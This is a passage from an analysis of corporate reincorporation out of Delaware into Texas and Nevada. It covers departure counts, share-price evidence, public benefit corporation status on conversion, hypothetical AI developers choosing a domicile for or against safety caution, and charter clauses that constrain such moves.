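When Tesla's shareholders voted to move the company to Texas, they could not have known exactly what they were choosing. Eleven months later, Texas enacted SB 29, which allowed Tesla to adopt its 3% threshold. Shareholders who approve a new domicile also accept whatever its legislature does next, though Delaware's shareholders face the same risk, as SB 21 showed.

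### How many companies have left

Jetley and Mulford count 33 listed companies worth at least $250 million that left Delaware between January 1, 2024 and July 1, 2026, and five that moved there. Twelve of the 33 left in the first half of 2026, seven for Texas and five for Nevada. The largest was Dell, worth $258 billion, whose founder held 78% of the votes.

That is a small share. There were 3,579 listed companies of that size with US headquarters in mid-2026. If two-thirds of them were Delaware corporations, about 1.4% of that group moved their incorporation out of Delaware in two and a half years. Smaller companies move too, sometimes into Delaware. LexBlog's list for 2026 includes LQR House, the company that paid large settlements under Nevada law, which is moving to Delaware.

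*The race for corporate America* (Anderson, 2026) counts 29 announced moves to Nevada and Texas from any state by the middle of 2026, compared with 36 in all of 2025, so the pace is increasing. According to Foley & Lardner, a substantial majority of the companies that proposed a move between January 2024 and March 2026 were technology companies with founders in charge or controlling shareholders. Some AI developers fit that description. *Is “DExit” real?* (Hoggatt, Litowitz and colleagues) reports that Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, moved to Nevada in July 2025 and urged the companies it invests in to do the same.

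Estimates of Delaware's share of new listings depend heavily on the sample. For 2025, Jetley and Mulford put it at 77%, while the investment bank Houlihan Lokey put it just under 62%. In the first half of 2026, Delaware companies made up 87% of the larger new listings but only 7% of their combined value, because SpaceX, which is incorporated elsewhere, was worth far more than all the others combined. Delaware's share by value for all of 2026 should be much higher, because Anthropic, a Delaware company, listed in November.

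### What share prices can show

Evidence on whether domicile affects share prices is mixed. In 2001 the law professor Robert Daines found that Delaware companies were worth more than similar companies elsewhere from 1981 to 1996. Guhan Subramanian found in 2004 that the advantage was limited to small companies and disappeared after 1996. Two studies of Nevada, one by Donelson and Yust and one by Eldar, also conflict. SMU Cox has studied how share prices responded to the recent moves, but as of April 2026 it still described the results as provisional.

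Valihura doubted, with good reason, that stock prices could isolate the effect of a change in law. If moving to Nevada made a $500 billion company worth 0.5% less, shareholders would lose $2.5 billion, but a large technology company's shares can easily move more than 0.5% on an ordinary day. Investors may also have expected the relocation for months, and companies often announce other news at the same time.

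Even a clear estimate of how a move affects share price would reveal little about safety, because share price measures what the move is worth to shareholders. The price might rise because the company will spend less on pointless lawsuits, or because investors expect the board to take more risks that fall on the public. The number of departures is also a poor measure of competition between states, because the threat of leaving can change the law for companies that stay. Delaware passed SB 21 partly to stop companies leaving.

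### Whether a public benefit corporation keeps its status

A Delaware PBC that converts into another state's corporation doesn't keep its Delaware PBC status, because Delaware's PBC rules apply only to Delaware corporations. To stay a PBC in Texas, or become a benefit corporation in Nevada, it must adopt the new state's form in its new founding documents. Otherwise it becomes an ordinary corporation.

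Section 266 requires no separate vote to give up public benefit corporation (PBC) status in a move to another state. Unless the charter says otherwise, the majority that approves the move can therefore also end the company's duty to balance profit against the public interest. Even if the company remains a PBC, Texas gives its directors less protection by default than Delaware does.

A class of shareholders may be able to block the move. For companies incorporated before August 1, 2022, section 266(k) extends any merger veto in the charter to conversions, unless the charter expressly provides otherwise. That would cover Anthropic, which was incorporated in 2021. A newer company's charter must mention conversions specifically for the veto to cover them. OpenAI's PBC needs the OpenAI Foundation's approval for a conversion that weakens the PBC's mission. Section 266(j) prevents the Foundation,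 as a charity, from using a conversion to shed its charitable status.

### A founder who wants faster releases

Suppose the test-case developer is an ordinary Delaware corporation whose founder holds 55% of the votes. The founder thinks the directors spend too long on safety reviews and wants to move the company to Texas.

As majority holder, the founder can already replace the directors under Delaware law to get a release approved, unless the charter prevents it. Moving to Texas would add protection from lawsuits if something goes wrong. In Delaware, the pension fund could request the minutes after an accident and bring an oversight suit by itself. In Texas, the directors could adopt a 3% ownership threshold for such suits, which would prevent the fund from suing alone. Cautious directors would also lose the argument that approving a reckless release might get the whole board sued.

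The board has to propose the move, so the directors could refuse. A controlling founder could replace them with people who will agree. The other shareholders could vote against the move, but Tripadvisor's minority shareholders did so and were outvoted. Dissenting shareholders would have no appraisal rights, and a judge would apply the business judgment rule if the move was not made to avoid existing or threatened lawsuits or with a particular transaction in mind.

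The move might not count as made on a "clear day" if the head of safety had already warned the board about a particular model and the directors planned to release it once the company was in Texas. The fund could use Valihura's footnote to argue that the directors were already taking steps towards a breach. A well-advised founder would therefore move the company before discussing release dates. The company would still be subject to California's SB 53 after the move, and its directors could be liable in Texas for knowingly breaking that law.

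### A board that wants protection for caution

Suppose the developer has no controlling shareholder, and its ten directors expect to have to cancel a profitable model one day to protect the public. In Delaware, minutes like those in version B would expose them to a claim of bad faith. Nevada's constituency statute and limit on damages would remove most of that risk, and shareholders there would find it harder to remove the directors between elections.

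Winning the shareholder vote would be the hard part. Datadog, a software company whose two founders together held about 30% of the votes, got 57% support for its move to Nevada. A widely held AI developer would depend on the votes of large institutions, which have little reason to help directors give up profits. The institutions might agree if the board explained that a serious accident would hurt their other investments.

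The directors would also have to move the company before the dispute. If they cancelled the model while the company was incorporated in Delaware, received the fund's complaint and then proposed moving to Nevada, Delaware law would still govern the cancellation. The fund could attack the move as an attempt to escape an existing claim, and the directors might have to prove that it was fair.

Becoming a Delaware PBC is usually a better choice than moving to Nevada. It takes the same majority vote, and it protects a deliberate sacrifice of profit more clearly than Nevada's statute does. Shareholders would keep their access to minutes, and the oversight duty would still apply. Nevada's law would also protect any later board that ignored its safety staff. The exception is a board mainly worried about losing its seats, since the PBC form doesn't make directors harder to remove.

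### What to write into the charter

Founders and early investors can make either kind of move harder while they still agree about safety. Delaware's default rules leave them several gaps to fill:

| Who might object | Default power over a conversion | What a charter could add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Directors | A majority of the board must propose it | Approval by named safety directors or a larger majority |
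| Minority shareholders | They can vote, but a controller can outvote them | A separate majority of shares the controller doesn't own |
| A safety trust with its own class of shares | No separate vote unless the charter gives one | A veto over conversions, mergers and charter amendments |
| Shareholders of a listed company who lose the vote | They can sell their shares, but usually have no appraisal rights | A right to sell their shares to the company at a set price |

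The clause has to cover every route out. In a 1998 case, Avatex's preferred shareholders got a vote on a merger because the company's charter covered changes made "by merger, consolidation or otherwise". Hunton Andrews Kurth recommends mentioning conversions expressly, even in older charters that the 2022 law already helps. The clause should also restrict sales and exclusive licences of important models. Otherwise a founder could keep the company in Delaware but transfer its most dangerous model to an affiliate in another state.

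If a charter clause requires more votes than the statute does, Delaware requires the same larger vote to repeal it. This protects the clause from a bare majority, but it could also keep a careful company in Delaware if the state's law became less favourable to caution. A flat ban on moving is therefore riskier than a conditional one. The charter could allow a conversion only if the new founding documents kept the company's public purpose, the safety trust's powers and shareholders' access to board minutes, and only if no dispute over a release was pending.
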